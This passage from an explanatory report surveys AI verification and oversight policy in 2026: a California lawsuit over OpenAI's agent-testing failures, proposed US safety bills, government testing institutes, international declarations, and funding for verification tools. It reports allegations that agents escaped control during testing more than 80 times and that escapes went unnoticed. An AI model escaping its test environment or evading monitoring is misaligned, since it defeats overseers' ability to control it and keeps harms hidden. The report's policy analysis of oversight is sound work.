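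The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public by claiming to test models under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appears to single the company out for a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

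California alleges that OpenAI admitted to state investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Different definitions of an incident may explain part of the gap, but the allegation bears on how far officials can rely on voluntary disclosure. If the figures are right, the public knew of about a third of the cases, and the full count emerged through a state investigation.

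Even the higher figure comes from OpenAI. The complaint says the company refused to give details of every incident and answered subpoenas mostly with public material, plus redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. California can therefore use the figure against OpenAI but does not yet know whether it is complete.

The state wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices, take any profits that came from the alleged violations, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each of two defendants. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted only 80 incidents as violations, or $5 billion if it counted a violation for each of a million people misled. An order to change practices may matter more than either sum, because a judge could require OpenAI to produce evidence of its safeguards regularly.

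Fifteen other states have jointly demanded information from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

### Proposed US laws

A federal law could set the same checks for the whole country. The most detailed company proposal became public on 16 October, when Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, and would let the government block a model only if it showed a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, but the company said the wording of that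 provision was not precise enough and would be rewritten.

The criticism of the court test is persuasive. Tests of dangerous capabilities are often inconclusive, as they were for Claude Mythos 5.2 and novel biological weapons. An inconclusive result lets the company go ahead if the government has to prove danger, but makes it wait if the company has to prove safety. Requiring the government to show that catastrophe is *imminent* would make its task even harder, because evaluators can show what a model can do but rarely when someone will misuse it.

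In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Developers would have to assess their risks and submit to outside tests, evaluators would work inside the laboratories, and the government could block risky training. A developer might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Evaluators inside a laboratory could see internal models and training records that visiting evaluators might miss. They would still need the right to choose what they examine and to report directly to the government, since the company could otherwise decide what they see.

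David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), meaning that companies have shaped regulation to serve their own interests, for example by creating costs that smaller rivals cannot afford. Anthropic has an interest in how Congress writes these rules, and parts of the October bill would have suited it. But a power to block training would restrict the largest developers most, including Anthropic, so the charge is more convincing against the October bill than against the November outline. Congress could answer much of the charge by exempting small developers and letting the government choose the evaluators.

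Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill on 24 September. According to Mills, it would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. A daily penalty gives a company a reason to correct a false statement quickly. After 30 days, the maximum would be $7.5 million, well above SB 53's limit for a single violation.

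### Testing by governments

Some governments test AI models though no law requires developers to take part. The UK's AISI tests models before release, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, works with companies under voluntary agreements. Australia also has an AI Safety Institute, and Anthropic has committed to joint evaluations with the institute in a memorandum with the Australian government, according to the Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*.

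Government AI institutes provide some of the best independent evidence. They can use classified knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks, and they don't depend on a developer's fees. But a company that dislikes their findings can still release the model, or give them less access next time.

### Letters, declarations and summits

On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The letter has no legal force, but the tools would supply technical capacity that most of the diplomatic statements lack.

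The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The alerts could be useful, since similar break-ins happened at several laboratories within months. But the text is a weak means of verification, because a signatory can skip a test and say it was not appropriate.

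Britain hopes to go further when it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office said on 30 November that the planned Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, beneficial use and independent checks. Of the declarations in the table, the compact has the best chance of including real verification, because governments have not yet settled its text. Negotiators would need to specify who carries out the checks and what they may inspect.

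The United States and China have agreed on very little that either country could verify. After a summit in September, the US announced a bilateral dialogue on AI and a channel for discussing AI incidents. In November, President Trump said the two countries had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while China's account was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

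Even a written promise of human control would be difficult to verify. An inspector might confirm that a weapon has a button for human approval, but not that the officer has the time and information to reject the machine's recommendation. The incident channel is more practical because officials could use it to ask about a suspicious event before treating the event as a violation, though the channel would not reveal a secret project.

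### Who pays for verification research

Much of the visible funding is for small projects and people new to the field. The AViD workshop's organisers offered quick research grants in May 2026. *AViD Workshop 2026* also lists an incubator run by Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, for people who want to start or join organisations working on these problems. IFP offered $10,000 for each winning proposal, plus help finding money and a team. RAND, Amodo Design and Lucid Computing were hiring people to build prototypes.

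Public money is also available, but not always for verification. Britain's ARIA commissioned the flexHEG designs. Australia gave its AI Safety Institute A$29.9 million over four years but did not explicitly task it with verifying agreements. A separate Australian office has long experience with nuclear and chemical inspections but no role in AI.

The Lowy Institute article proposes a publicly funded programme that would join the two. It argues that Australia has no leading AI developer to protect and that its 160 data centres could serve as test sites. The argument about test sites is stronger, because existing experiments on power use covered a single chip and their results need testing in working data centres. The article acknowledges that Australia's alliance with the United States would limit China's trust in any equipment Australia produced.

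There is a good case for public funding because companies have little reason to pay for some of these tools. A developer has reasons to prove which model it is running, but it gains much less from a device that shows a foreign government that it has not been training models. The tools also need far more money than a small grant would provide. Even 1% of the $10 billion upper estimate for Plan A's first verification hardware would be several times the Australian institute's four-year budget.

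### From paper to working systems

The methods themselves are at very different stages:

| Stage | Examples | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Government tests before release; signed reports showing which open model a server runs; chip-location software that customers may install | Participation is voluntary, and a determined owner may defeat the hardware |
| Pilot or laboratory | Google's test of a hidden Gemini model; FlashProve's proofs for Llama 4 Maverick; power sensing on one chip | Trials on the largest models and on whole data centres |
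| On paper | FlexHEGs; audited reports on how a company divides its compute; a neutral data centre for checking treaty claims | A complete working system |

Some methods have advanced quickly when a company had a reason to build them. In May, *AViD Workshop 2026* noted Anthropic's public commitment to develop a prototype that could prove which weights produced an output. Anthropic released FlashProve six months later. It has made no comparable public commitment to let a rival government check its training runs.

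None of the three laws in the table requires a developer to prove which model it is serving or to let an inspector repeat part of a training run. Regulators could start with the first, which is easier. The EU's code already calls for outside evaluations, so the AI Office could encourage developers to show that the public service uses the weights that evaluators tested. The office could do this without waiting for new chips or a treaty, although for the largest models it would probably have to accept spot checks on the developer's premises for now.
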